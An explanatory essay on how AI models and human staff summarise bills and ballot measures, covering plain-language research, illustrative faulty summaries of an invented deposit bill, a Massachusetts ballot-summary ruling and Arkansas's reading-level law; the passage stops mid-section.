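# Neutrality and accuracy when AI models simplify disputed laws, bills and ballot measures

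## How laws are turned into short plain summaries, and how that goes wrong

A plain-language summary of a law briefly explains, in everyday words, what a legal text does or would do. Voters read these summaries in official guides and on ballots. Journalists on deadline work from them, and legislators rely on them for the many bills they have no time to read. Lawyers and legislative staff used to write nearly all of them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write many of them, often with nobody checking the result. A summary can misstate what the law would do, or it can get every statement right and still favour one side of the dispute.

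### Bills, statutes and ballot measures

A bill is a proposed law, and a statute is a law that a legislature has already passed. Voters decide ballot measures directly, and California's rules distinguish three kinds. Citizens draft an initiative and collect signatures to get it onto the ballot. The Idaho Supreme Court describes the initiative as a power to legislate that Idaho's constitution reserves to the people. In a referendum, voters decide whether a statute passed by the legislature should stand. The legislature can also put its own measure on the ballot, as California's did in 2024 with Proposition 5. A California Courts opinion explains that Proposition 5 proposed to amend the state constitution so that 55 percent of voters could approve bonds for infrastructure and affordable housing.

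The operative text, which unlike a summary has legal force, is hard to read, partly because of its long words but also because most bills amend existing laws instead of setting out a new one in full. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1968* (2010), a bill about ballot titles, opens with a list of 23 sections of the state's Elections Code that it would amend, and readers cannot tell what the amendments do without consulting the code. California bills therefore carry a digest by the Legislative Counsel, the legislature's lawyer, which sets out what "existing law requires" and then what the bill would change.

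Another California Legislature bill, *AB 753* (2009), redefined "ballot label" by replacing a phrase about "cardboard, paper or other material placed on the front of a voting machine" with "the ballot". Formatting distinguishes the deleted words from the added ones, so without it the old and new wording run together in one garbled sentence.

In an early trial of AI summaries, Plural Policy (2023), a company that tracks legislation, found that the model summarized some Minnesota bills incorrectly because it confused existing law with the proposed text. Giving the model only the changed words did not fix this. A bill that raises the minimum wage from $12 to $15 may change a single character, and nobody could tell from that character alone that the bill is about wages. Plural's staff found a combination of models and prompts that worked much better. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but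 legislatures still draft bills in the same way.

### Who writes the official summaries, and in how many words

Staff usually write the official summaries of bills. Committee staff wrote the Florida Senate's *2026E Bill Summaries* (2026), which include a note that they do not represent any senator's opinion. Research staff in each chamber write the Arizona Legislature's *Session Summaries*, which include a note that they are not meant to be exhaustive. The Congressional Research Service, a nonpartisan office that works for both chambers, writes the summaries for Congress.

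Ballot measures need a ballot title, the official short description that voters see. Some states divide it into a title, a summary and a label. In California and Idaho the attorney general writes it, and in both states that office is elected and partisan.

State laws set tight word limits for ballot titles and summaries. The California Elections Code's *Section 9051* (2023) allows 100 words for the title and summary together, not counting a statement of the cost to government. The label on the ballot itself is limited to 75 words, including the cost. The label's text is followed by the names of supporters and opponents, with at most 125 characters for each side and no political parties. For county measures, *Elections Code section 9105* allows the county's lawyer up to 500 words. The Idaho Statutes' *Review of initiative and referendum measures by attorney general* limits the short title,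 which appears at the foot of every signature sheet, to 20 words and a longer general title to 200.

Within those limits, California and Idaho both require "a true and impartial statement of the purpose of the measure". California adds that the wording must "neither be an argument, nor be likely to create prejudice". Idaho also forbids wording likely to create prejudice, but it forbids arguments only if they are made "intentionally". Anyone dissatisfied with a title in Idaho may appeal to the state's supreme court.

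### What models now do

Commercial bill-tracking services have gone furthest in using AI to summarise bills. Rogers (2024) announced in May 2024 that BillTrack50 had used AI to summarise every bill from sessions active in 2017 or later. The service has since extended this to all the bills in its database, according to BillTrack50's *AI Generated Bill Summaries*. The model uses each bill's title, text and any state summary, and writes a new summary for each new version of the bill. LexisNexis does much the same in State Net, its legislative database, for versions loaded since 16 December 2025. It skips very short and very long documents, which still leaves more than 95% of bills. It also excludes budget bills, resolutions and ballot measures.

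BillTrack50 is pleased with the accuracy of its summaries but does not guarantee it, and tells users to read the full text of any bill that matters to them. The Better Utah Institute, a policy group with its own bill tracker, marks summaries that its staff have not yet reviewed and warns more bluntly that these summaries "can make mistakes and leave things out".

Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024) reported that the Congressional Research Service was developing five models, hoping to clear a large backlog of summaries. Two years later, the Service's director, Karen Donfried, gave a House committee the results, which FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) covered. The Service had tested six models on about 1,000 bills, and under 3% of the output met its standards. Some of the failures may not have been legal mistakes, because the standards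 cover coherence, relevance and objectivity as well as accuracy. The tests also ran over two years, so the older results probably reflect models that newer ones had overtaken by the time of the hearing. In the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, Donfried describes breaking the job into steps and using AI first to pick out the bills that are heading for a vote.

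Members' offices are already using AI. In the same week, Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that "most staff" use AI, after one of her amendment summaries reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it.

Some voters also ask chatbots for help with their ballots. About half of American adults used chatbots by June 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Far fewer use them to learn about elections; Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* puts the share at 10 to 15 percent. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going over his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?*, a woman in Los Angeles photographs her ballot and asks Claude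 whom to choose.

Most of these stories concern candidates, but chatbots are an obvious tool for understanding ballot measures too. Californians had 14 propositions to vote on in November 2026, and for Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026), a reporter tried three chatbots on his own California ballot. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot they had built to draw on California's official voter guide. During the state's 2024 election, some participants learned about three initiatives from the chatbot, and others from the digital guide itself.

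The companies say they aim for neutrality, but their products may not achieve it. OpenAI says that it monitors bias to keep ChatGPT's answers "politically neutral", and Anthropic says that Claude should help people reach their own conclusions. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots got voting facts wrong. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* (Hsu), the political scientist Adam Berinsky, whose team is studying chatbots' election answers, said that voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

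### The terms

People use the word "summary" for two different operations. Simplification rewrites a text in easier words while trying to keep all its content. Summarisation shortens a text by keeping only some of its content. A 100-word account of a measure that fills many pages has to be summarisation, however plain its style, because someone must choose what to include.

Summaries of the same measure can differ widely in what they include, as two accounts of one Utah resolution show. The Utah Legislature's *Resolution Encouraging Innovation in Legislative Analysis and Information Services* (2026) urged legislative staff to explore AI as a way to make their analyses clearer. It did not get far. FastDemocracy's bill tracker (2026) shows that a committee reported it favourably on 4 March, but the Senate struck its enacting clause two days later. The official general description is a single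 sentence that says only that the resolution encourages innovation. The AI summary from BillTrack50 (2026) spends much of its length on conditions such as human oversight, confidentiality, accuracy and staff training. The resolution would therefore seem a simple endorsement to someone reading the official description, but rather cautious to someone reading the AI summary.

Fidelity is how accurately a summary states what the operative text would do under existing law. Existing law matters because a bill's effect often depends on statutes it doesn't quote. A legal error is a statement or omission that would give a reader a false belief about the law's effect. Many omissions would not mislead a reader in this way, so they are not legal errors.

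Many legal errors in summaries involve legal force or cross-references. Legal force is whether a provision requires, permits or forbids something, which drafters signal with words such as "shall", "may" and "may not". A cross-reference makes the effect of one provision depend on another, often outside the text that the writer is summarising.

A summary is neutral if it doesn't favour a side through word choice, selection, order or emphasis. A summary that does favour a side is slanted, even if every statement in it is true. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, described slant by selection to NPR, saying that a chatbot might pick out the points that push a user further in the direction they were already leaning.

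### An invented bill and six bad summaries

The following one-sentence bill is invented.

> A landlord shall return a tenant's deposit within 30 days after the tenancy ends, unless the landlord has served notice of damage under section 12.

The bill adds the 30-day deadline. Section 12, which is already in the statute, gives the landlord 90 days after serving notice of damage. The bill doesn't change Section 12, so it doesn't include that section's text. If a tenancy ends on 1 June and the landlord has served no notice, the tenant should have the deposit back by 1 July. If the landlord served notice of damage on 10 June, the deadline moves to 8 September.

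Here is an accurate short version of the bill: "Landlords must return deposits within 30 days after a tenancy ends, or within 90 days of serving notice of damage." It has 20 words, the most Idaho allows for a short title, and the bill itself has only 25. The writer also had to look up section 12. Each of the summaries below is wrong in a different way.

| Failure | Faulty summary of the invented deposit bill |
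|---|---|
| Changed legal force | "A landlord may return a tenant's deposit within 30 days after the tenancy ends, unless the landlord has served notice of damage under section 12." |
| Dropped exception | "Landlords must return a tenant's deposit within 30 days after the tenancy ends." |
| Missed cross-reference | "Landlords must return a tenant's deposit within 30 days after the tenancy ends. If they have served notice of damage, there is no deadline." |
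| Overgeneralisation | "Businesses must return customers' deposits within 30 days after a contract ends, or within 90 days of serving notice of damage." |
| Slant towards tenants | "The bill protects renters from landlords who hold on to deposits." |
| Slant towards landlords | "The bill imposes a new deadline on property owners." |

Replacing "shall" with "may" changes the legal force. The other 24 words match the bill exactly, but a tenant who reads "may" will think the landlord can choose whether to repay. "Must" would have been a safe replacement.

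Dropping the exception counts as a legal error because it can give a reader a false belief about the law's effect. A tenant whose landlord served notice on 10 June would believe the money was due on 1 July, more than two months too early. The omission seems more forgivable because the 30-day rule is the general rule and a short summary has to leave something out.

The missed cross-reference is harder to catch. The claim that there is no deadline after notice of damage is wrong because section 12 sets one. But the bill itself sets none for that case, so someone who compared the summary with the bill line by line could easily miss the error. A more careful writer might copy the phrase "unless the landlord has served notice of damage under section 12" without explaining it. Every word would then be correct, but some readers would still guess that the landlord has no deadline or keeps the money.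 Whether to call that a legal error depends on what readers actually infer, which can't be determined from the text alone.

The overgeneralised version gets both deadlines right but misstates who the rule covers. It replaces "landlord", "tenant" and "tenancy" with "businesses", "customers" and "contract", which are easier words but also broader, so the rule seems to apply to car-hire firms and wedding venues too.

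The last two summaries contain no legal error, so a fact-checker would have to pass them both. The bill does protect renters from landlords who hold on to deposits, and it does impose a new deadline on property owners. But the wording of each summary is slanted. In the first, "protects" makes the bill sound like a rescue, and "landlords who hold on to deposits" suggests a common abuse, for which the bill offers no evidence. In the second, "imposes" makes the same sentence of the bill sound like a burden, and tenants aren't mentioned. Neither summary gives the length of the deadline, which both landlords and tenants would want to know.

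People disagree about whether a plain summary of a law can be both accurate and neutral. Some think a careful writer can state law plainly without losing anything, so a bad summary is just bad work. Others think simplifying a law changes what it says, because the technical words and the links between provisions carry part of the meaning. A third view is that a summary may be accurate but no single summary is neutral, since somebody has to decide what comes first and whom the sentence is about. The disagreement depends on several questions for which there is evidence: what courts have settled about disputed ballot summaries, how often models misstate the law when they shorten it, whether their summaries lean to one political side, whether wording changes what readers think and how they vote, and how far automatic checks and training can reduce legal errors and slant.

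## The view that law can be stated plainly without loss

Members of the plain-language movement, which has pressed for clearer legal writing since the 1970s, think that most of the difficulty of legal texts comes from how lawyers write, and that a careful writer can remove it without changing the law. They reject the defence, common among lawyers, that legal ideas are complicated and only technical wording can express them exactly. If the movement is right, a summary that turns "shall" into "may" or drops an exception contains an ordinary mistake that a better writer or model would have avoided.

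### From Mellinkoff to Kimble

The plain-language movement owes much to David Mellinkoff's *The Language of the Law* (1963). Mellinkoff called legal language wordy, unclear, pompous and dull, but his more damaging charge was that it isn't precise. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) traces his argument through two meanings of "precise". The word can mean exact, but lawyers constantly use words like "reasonable" and "substantial", which have no exact meaning. It can also mean that lawyers repeat the wording of older documents exactly, but that wording may itself be vague.

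Layman Allen, who wanted lawyers to use symbolic logic in drafting, counted eight possible readings of a fairly simple-looking section of the Uniform Sales Act. The section covers when a seller may rescind a sale, and courts tended to adopt only one of the readings. Allen also asked what "unless" means in a statute. The same question arises with the invented deposit bill, which requires repayment within 30 days "unless" the landlord has served notice of damage. This might mean only that landlords who serve no notice must meet the deadline, or it might also mean that landlords who serve notice are exempt from it. Someone who redrafted the bill as two plain sentences would have to choose between these readings.

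Joseph Kimble, a law professor, has been answering critics of the plain-language movement since 1990. Many of them object that the law needs its technical terms. In *Answering the Critics of Plain Language* (1995), Kimble agrees that it needs some, but cites a study in which terms of art, words with a special legal meaning, made up less than 3% of a document. He adds in *Flimsy claims for legalese and false criticisms of plain language* that plainer words can replace many of these terms, and that lawyers overestimate how settled the others are. If everyone agreed on what a term meant, courts wouldn't have to keep interpreting it. I would not rely too heavily on the 3% figure, because one term can decide a case.

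Kimble's other main argument is that clarity and precision usually go together, because rewriting a text plainly exposes ambiguities that the old style hid. Jack Stark, one of the critics, had argued that drafters should aim for accuracy, and that slowing readers down was "a trivial consideration". Kimble replied by listing laws that drafters had already rewritten. In Australia, for example, the Law Reform Commission of Victoria cut the state's complex Takeovers Code by almost half, and subject experts checked the new version repeatedly.

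Robyn Penman, a communication researcher, raised a different objection, that nobody had hard evidence that plain language helps readers. Kimble answered with a series of experiments. People who listened to jury instructions understood 45% of the original versions and 59% of the plain ones. For two other sets of instructions, comprehension rose from 51% to 80% and from 65% to 80%. Readers of a medical consent form answered 2.36 questions out of 5 correctly before the rewrite and 4.52 after it. Lawyers and law students took a third to a half as long to understand plain versions of legislation as they took with the originals. In a study of four legal documents, plain-language techniques roughly halved readers' errors on three, but errors on the fourth, an insurance policy, went up and fell only after the writers revised it again and added examples.

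### What makes contracts hard to read

Most of those rewrites changed many things at once, so they can't show which features of legal prose make it hard to understand. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, tried to separate the features' effects. They compared contracts with nine other kinds of English in a corpus of about 10 million words, and found four features that were unusually common in the contracts: rare words, passive verbs, non-standard capitals and centre-embedded clauses. They then ran two experiments, with 184 participants in all, to test how these features affected comprehension and recall.

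A centre-embedded clause sits in the middle of another clause, so readers must remember the first half of the outer clause until they reach the second. In this invented example, the definition of "deposit" interrupts the rule: "A deposit, which means any sum that a tenant pays as security and includes a pet fee, falls due 30 days after the tenancy ends." Moving the definition to its own sentence keeps almost every word and leaves the rule unchanged: "A deposit falls due 30 days after the tenancy ends. 'Deposit' means any sum that a tenant pays as security, and includes a pet fee."

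The researchers' department, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, says that removing centre-embedding, where one clause sits inside another, helped readers most. Replacing rare words such as "lessee" and "lessor" with "tenant" and "landlord" also helped. Passive verbs and unusual capitalisation made no difference.

The result for passives conflicts with writing guides, which usually tell lawyers to prefer active verbs. It also conflicts with *Tackling Legalese* (2014), which reports experiments in which people did significantly worse with jury instructions that contained passive verbs and presupposed information. But these people heard the instructions and couldn't go back over a sentence. The plain versions also removed both features together, so the passives may not account for the whole difference. In *What did I sign?*, another experiment with contracts, centre-embedding hindered recall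 more than passives did, which supports a middle position. Its plain versions helped people with more and less language experience about equally.

Lawyers have trouble with legalese too. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* describes a follow-up in which 105 American attorneys took the same kind of test. They remembered about 45% of the legalese and more than 50% of the plain versions, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in 2023. Non-lawyers had remembered about 38% of the legalese and 45 to 50% of the plain versions, so they did at least as well with plain wording as lawyers did with the original.

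A second group of more than 100 lawyers rated the plain versions of the contracts as better written, more acceptable to clients and just as enforceable. The enforceability rating is weaker evidence than it seems that nothing is lost. Ken Adams, who wrote a manual on drafting contracts, points out in Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* that the researchers had given both versions the same meaning, so asking whether they were equally enforceable was "like asking people whether the earth is flat or round".

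Adams dislikes legalese, but he complains that the one pair of extracts he saw contained oddities such as "inter se", which are easy to reject, and none of the stock phrases that lawyers argue over, such as "indemnify and hold harmless". Lawyers would be more reluctant to give up those phrases. A plain version of such a phrase would also arguably change its meaning, so the researchers could not have used it in a test that held meaning constant. The experiments therefore show that plain wording helps when people agree on the meaning, but not how often they agree on it.

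### Why people write laws in legalese

If complicated ideas required complicated sentences, people should write that way whenever they explain a law. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) tested this in *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*. They asked 200 people, recruited online, to write laws against crimes such as arson and drunk driving, and stories about someone committing such crimes. In the laws, 48.1% of sentences contained centre-embedding, compared with 5.8% in the stories. The researchers also suspected that legalese builds up as lawyers add conditions to old text, so half the time they gave participants some of the details late, to be worked into an existing draft, but this made no significant difference.

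Laws are hard to compare fairly with stories, which needn't list the conditions of an offence. The second experiment made a fairer comparison, and one closer to a summariser's work. Eighty people wrote laws and also, as if they were tour guides, described laws for foreign visitors. The descriptions had to cover what counts as the crime and how it is punished. Although the two kinds of text had the same kind of content, centre-embedding appeared in 54.6% of sentences in the laws and 25.7% in the descriptions. MIT News' *MIT study explains why laws are written in an incomprehensible style* overstates this result by reporting that participants did not use centre-embedding in the descriptions at all.

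This is probably the best evidence that the ideas themselves don't make legal writing complex. But the researchers coded the structure of the sentences, not whether the descriptions got the law right. A tour guide could have written a simpler sentence by leaving out a condition.

Martínez and colleagues think that people use legalese to give a law authority, much as they use rhyme to make a spell sound like one. *The socio-pragmatic function of linguistic complexity in the domain of law*, a later test of this idea, gives it only partial support. Heavy jargon made provisions seem more authoritative, but only when the syntax was simple and the word "shall" was absent. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity*, Martínez (2024) analysed every law that Congress passed between 1951 and 2022 and found that they remained far more complex than other kinds of writing. A summary has no legal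 force, so it doesn't need this authority, and its writer has even less reason to copy the style.

### Testing with readers

The insurance policy that got worse before it got better shows why writers can't judge plainness on their own. The international plain-language standard, ISO 24495, is based on the same view. Part 1, published in 2023, defines plain language by what readers can do with a document, not by word length. Its four principles are that readers get what they need, can easily find it, can easily understand it and can easily use it. Easy words and clear sentences come under the third. Under the fourth, writers should evaluate a document while they draft it, test it with readers and keep checking how people use it. Part 2, published in 2025, applies these principles to legal documents.

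Software can make a text look plain without satisfying the first principle. *Senseful Consense* (Bećirović, Dao and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of plain language partly from the standard and applies it to cookie banners, the notices that ask for consent to tracking, on 200 websites. The plain wording lowered the reading level from college graduate to seventh grade, according to readability formulas, but it could not make up for legally required details that the banners left out. Rewording a bill summary would likewise not restore an exception that the summary omits.

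Kimble recommends testing documents that many people will read. This advice suits a ballot label, which millions of voters may see. It is less suited to a service that mass-produces summaries, such as BillTrack50, but even that service could test a sample.

### When a model does the rewriting

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomised trial of simplification by a language model. The team at Google wanted to make texts easier to read with as little loss as possible, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and fast model. One judge model scored how readable each rewrite was. Another split the original into separate claims, checked the rewrite against them, and penalised anything missing, distorted or added. A third model then revised the simplification instructions to raise the combined score,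 and the team stopped after 824 rounds.

In the trial, 4,563 people read short texts on six subjects, in the original version, a simplified one, or both, and answered two multiple-choice questions on each. The researchers had written the questions from the originals without seeing the rewrites. When readers could look back at the text, simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles but only 3.5 for law.

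The legal result comes from five texts and 806 people, whom the team divided among six conditions. Three of the texts were Wikipedia passages about legal doctrines, one was a clause from a sample rental agreement, and one was a safety disclosure from a California property form, so none was a bill or a statute.

The rewrites give some support to both sides. The property form includes a warning that a pool barrier "may not be in compliance" with safety standards. In a statute, "may not" usually forbids something, but here it means only that the barrier might fall short. The model wrote "might not meet", which is plainer and more precise, as Kimble would predict.

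It did worse with a passage on estoppel, a doctrine that stops people from going back on certain claims. The passage contrasts procedural matters with "substantive rights", meaning rights that belong to the content of the law and not to how courts run a case. The model changed this to "important rights", which is easier to understand but loses the contrast. Neither question about the passage tested this distinction, so readers could miss it and still get full marks.

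Simplification also made readers more confident, including on the legal texts. Guidroz and colleagues warn that confidence is a poor guide to comprehension. On some questions people did worse with the simplified text, and the team could not tell whether this was due to chance or to the model distorting the meaning. If the model did distort the meaning, the added confidence would make the problem worse.

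### From a short passage to a 100-word summary

Nearly all these experiments concern simplification, and the plain versions were about as long as the originals. A ballot summary cuts much more of the text. The table compares some of the rewrites with a 10,000-word measure whose summary has to fit California's 100-word limit.

| Text | Reduction in length | How the writer achieved it |
|---|---|---|
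| Rental clause in the Google trial | From about 95 words to about 80 | Easier wording for the same points |
| Britain's Timeshare Act 1992 | About 25% | A new design and plainer wording |
| Victoria's Takeovers Code | Almost half | A full redraft, with checks by experts |
| One main section of Australia's Corporations Law | From 15,000 words to 2,000 | A redraft that also removed requirements |
| A 10,000-word measure in 100 words | 99% | Leaving out almost everything |

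The Corporations Law comes closest to the last row, but its drafters were proposing a new law, so they could drop requirements they thought unnecessary. A summariser who drops a requirement only hides it from the reader, because it is still in force.

The Law Reform Commission of Victoria, itself part of the movement, acknowledged that one of its plain versions might contain errors, but attributed any errors to the difficulty of translating the original, and particularly of understanding it. It said drafters should ideally write laws in plain English from the beginning. But a person or model summarising a bill must translate the text the legislature has produced, including its cross-references.

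Guidroz and colleagues tried longer texts in their pilot studies, but dropped them because readers began to search for the answers instead of reading for comprehension. That was sensible for their purposes, but it means we can't learn from their trial how well people understand a long bill from a short account of it. A better test would have lawyers write questions from the full bill, covering its exceptions and its effect on existing law. Some people would then answer them with the bill in front of them, some with a 100-word summary, and some with a plain version long enough to keep everything. Comparing the last two groups would show how much understanding is lost through brevity, apart from any benefit of plain words.

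Even without such a test, the evidence shows that a summariser who has decided to mention a rule can nearly always state it in a plain sentence, and that readers will understand it better. The accurate version of the deposit bill took 20 words, including the exception. For a long bill, the harder task is deciding which rules to mention. The first principle of the ISO standard, to start from what readers need, offers some guidance. That need is fairly clear for a rental agreement, where tenants have to know what they owe and when, but the two campaigns on a disputed ballot measure are likely to disagree about what voters need to know.

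## The view that simplifying a law changes what it says

Critics of the plain-language movement mostly accept that a drafter can put a rule into a short, clear sentence, but they doubt that the sentence tells an untrained reader what the law is. A rule's effect depends partly on definitions, judgments and other statutes, so someone can understand every word of the rule and still be wrong about what it does. If the critics are right, even a careful summary of a law risks an error like the missed cross-reference in the summary of the deposit bill, and easier words do not reduce that risk.

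### Law as an expertise

Francis Bennion, who drafted British statutes, was one of the plain-language movement's most persistent critics. In *Want to know the law?* (1994), he argued that people without legal training can no more fully understand technical legal language than they can technical medical language. He listed five kinds of legal technicality. Reformers usually attack two of them, foreign phrases and archaisms such as "hereby", which a writer can often replace. The other three are terms of art, reliance on legal doctrines, and reliance on other legal sources such as statutes and judgments.

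Lay readers have the most trouble when a law relies on doctrines and sources, because its text need not mention them. One of Bennion's examples is the rule that nobody should be condemned without being heard. Lawyers know to read a statute with that rule in mind, but other readers may find no reference to it that they could look up.

Bennion thought it dangerous to let people believe they can understand a technical text without help, because they may then unknowingly break the law. An obscure text at least leads its readers to consult a lawyer. In the Google trial, simplified texts made people more confident as well as slightly more accurate, which gives this worry some support. Webb and Geyer (2019) add in *The Drafters' Dance* that the information age has widened the range of people who deal with legislation directly, so more readers now run this risk.

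Rewording can also change the law by accident. The drafter of Britain's Companies Act 1981 modernised the language of earlier Acts. According to Bennion, a judge later held that the new wording had unintentionally allowed foreign subsidiaries to buy shares in their English parent companies. The judge treated the case as a warning against rewording a statute merely to make it shorter and easier to read.

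Sometimes, though, a law is hard to follow because its policy is complicated. Bennion began the Sex Discrimination Act 1975 with a simple sentence saying that a person discriminates against a woman by treating her less favourably than a man because of her sex. The officials instructing him then added exceptions, conditions and refinements, many in response to trade unions, women's groups and employers. Rewording could not have removed these. The experiments with contracts varied only the style, so they don't refute this point.

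The legal scholar Rabeea Assy argued more broadly, in *Can the Law Speak Directly to its Subjects?* (2011), that using the law takes skills beyond understanding its words, and that the plain-language movement had hidden the law's complexity by concentrating on style. His main example is litigation. Voters don't have to litigate a ballot measure, so much of his argument doesn't apply to ballot summaries. But they do have to predict what the measure would change, which is partly a legal skill too.

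None of this rules out summaries. Another critic, Hunt, whose argument Agora summarises, thinks that plain drafting makes laws vaguer, and that drafting a law and communicating it should be separate jobs. Bennion likewise wanted official explanations for the public to be both comprehensible and accurate, but he believed nobody could manage both where the law itself was obscure. Where it was clear, he held lawyers responsible for explaining it and recommended testing their explanations on real users. The sceptics' best claim is therefore the fairly modest one that nobody can write or check a summary of a law by reading that law alone, as a Massachusetts tax case shows.

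### The Massachusetts tax summary

In August 2025, ten Massachusetts voters filed a petition to cut the state's personal income tax from 5% to 4%. The attorney general, Andrea Campbell, wrote the "fair, concise summary" that the state constitution requires. Eight other voters sued, arguing that the summary was wrong about capital gains. On 18 June 2026, the state's highest court agreed with them in *Lewis Finfer & others vs. Attorney General & others* (Georges, 2026).

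Massachusetts divides income into three classes. Part A covers interest, dividends and short-term capital gains. Part C covers long-term capital gains, which are profits on assets held for more than a year. Part B covers everything else, including wages and salaries. The petition would replace two subparagraphs of the tax statute, one that sets the rate on interest and dividends and one that sets the Part B rate. Both rates would fall to 4.67% in 2027, 4.33% in 2028 and 4% from 2029.

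The petition didn't change a third subparagraph, which taxes most Part C income at whatever rate applies to Part B. Cutting the tax on wages would therefore also cut the tax on most long-term gains.

| Income | What the petition's text does | Rate from 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest and dividends (Part A) | Sets a new rate | 4% |
| Wages, salaries and other Part B income | Sets a new rate | 4% |
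| Long-term capital gains (Part C) | Nothing | 4% for most gains, because existing law applies the Part B rate |

Someone who made a $100,000 profit on shares after owning them for five years would normally owe $5,000 in tax under current law. If the petition passed, they would normally owe $4,000 on the same profit made in 2029.

According to Campbell's summary, the law would lower the tax rates on interest and dividends and on "personal taxable income other than interest, dividends or capital gain income", with wages and salaries as examples. The quoted phrase is quite a good translation of "Part B taxable income", because Part B is what remains after Parts A and C, and a tax lawyer would recognise the category. But the court was concerned with ordinary voters, and in ordinary English "other than" means "except for". A reasonable voter would conclude that the tax on capital gains would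 stay the same, which was false for most long-term gains.

Campbell replied that the summary had at most left out an "ancillary follow-on effect". The petition didn't amend the subparagraph on long-term gains, and the summary didn't say that it did. But at the hearing she acknowledged that a "third rate" would change.

The petition's supporters made a cleverer argument, that if "other than" put capital gains outside the tax cut, it must put interest and dividends outside it too, since the same phrase covers all three. But the summary had just included interest and dividends in the cut, so they said voters would read the phrase as a label for a class of income, not as a list of exclusions. This is logical, but it is a lot to expect a voter to work out in a polling booth. Interest and dividends also appear elsewhere in the summary and capital gains don't, so the natural conclusion is that the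 capital gains rate stays at 5%.

The supporters also pointed out that the legislature could separate the two rates before the election. The court refused to speculate about future statutes and judged the summary against the law as it stood.

Georges accepted that a summary need not cover every side effect of a measure, but an attorney general who does address one must get it right. Campbell might therefore have been safer saying less. The official one-sentence statement of what a "yes" vote would do refers to "other personal taxable income such as wages and salaries". It is vaguer than the summary and doesn't mention capital gains, but nothing in it is false.

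Under the court's earlier decisions, a mistake in a summary does not always invalidate it, because voters may learn the truth from the measure itself or from public debate. That couldn't happen here because the petition never mentions capital gains, so a voter who read it alongside the summary would have found nothing to contradict the error. People who signed the petition could not even compare the two on the signature forms, which carried the summary without the text. The court also doubted that campaign materials would correct a false statement in a summary that voters expect to be neutral.

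The court also could not order a corrected summary. The state constitution allows a petition to be amended but provides no way to revise its summary after supporters have collected signatures, and more than 85,000 people had signed forms bearing the faulty one. The measure therefore came off the ballot. GBH, Boston's public broadcaster, reported that a poll that week had found 66% support for the tax cut. Jim Stergios, whose Pioneer Institute had backed the petition, complained that voters were losing their say because of a drafting error they had no control over. His complaint about the remedy is reasonable, but the summary was still inaccurate.

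### Why comparing the texts would not have found the error

A careful editor who checked Campbell's summary against the petition, claim by claim, would have approved it. The petition lowers the rate on interest and dividends and the rate on Part B income, as the summary says. The summary describes Part B much as the statute defines it, and the percentages and dates match.

The deposit bill at least contains the words "under section 12", so the reader knows to look something up. The petition contains no such pointer, because the subparagraph on long-term gains depends on the Part B rate, not the other way round. To find the link, a summariser has to search the rest of the tax code for provisions that rely on the one the measure changes, rather than just follow up the references in the petition.

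A model summarizing the Massachusetts petition from only its text and the official summary could get capital gains right only if its training data had covered the state's tax code. An entailment check, which automatically tests whether a source text supports a statement, would have the same weakness if the petition were its only source.

The case is weaker evidence that the plain wording caused the error. A voter who read only the petition wouldn't have learned about the cut for capital gains either. But "Part B taxable income" means nothing to most voters, so it is unlikely to give them any belief about capital gains, whereas the translation gave them a false one.

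### A reading score written into law

Arkansas's *Act 602*, which the governor approved on 14 April 2025, forbids the attorney general from certifying a ballot title "with a reading level above eighth grade". The legislators said they wanted to protect voters from confusing and misleading measures. The limit covers statewide measures that citizens propose, but not amendments that the legislature puts on the ballot.

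The Act measures reading level with the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level formula, which converts the average length of sentences and words into an American school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Word length strongly affects the score. A text that averages two syllables a word cannot score below 8.4, even if every sentence is one word long. The First Amendment to the US Constitution scores 9.6. In the lawsuit over the Act, a witness reported a score of 12.7 for the sentence "This measure amends the Arkansas Constitution." Counting its six words and thirteen syllables by hand gives 12.3, so the score may also depend on the software, which the Act doesn't specify.

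The formula does not measure accuracy. The accurate summary of the deposit bill from earlier reads: "Landlords must return deposits within 30 days after a tenancy ends, or within 90 days of serving notice of damage." It has 20 words in one sentence and, with the numbers read aloud, 34 syllables. The sentence length contributes 0.39 × 20 = 7.8 and the word length 11.8 × 34 ÷ 20 = 20.06. Subtracting 15.59 gives a score of 12.3, far above the Arkansas limit.

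A shorter version could read, "Landlords must pay back the deposit in 30 days." With 9 words and 13 syllables, it scores 3.51 + 17.04 − 15.59, or about 5.0, and would pass easily. But it omits the 90-day rule and doesn't specify when the 30 days begin. A sponsor who cared only about the score would have reason to prefer it. Changing "must" to "may" would make the duty optional without changing the score, because both words have one syllable.

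### Two rejections and two court orders

Protect AR Rights, a group proposing an amendment to the state constitution, found the limit hard to meet. The attorney general, Tim Griffin, twice rejected its ballot titles because of their reading level. His first rejection, Arkansas Attorney General's *Opinion No. 2025-037* (2025), also sets out the older rules for ballot titles. A title may not omit an "essential fact" that would make voters think again, but it must be short enough for people to vote within the ten minutes that state law allows. It must also avoid technical terms that voters won't readily understand. Act 602 added the reading-level limit to these rules. Griffin notes that a title need not summarise existing law, although the Massachusetts case shows how important that information can be.

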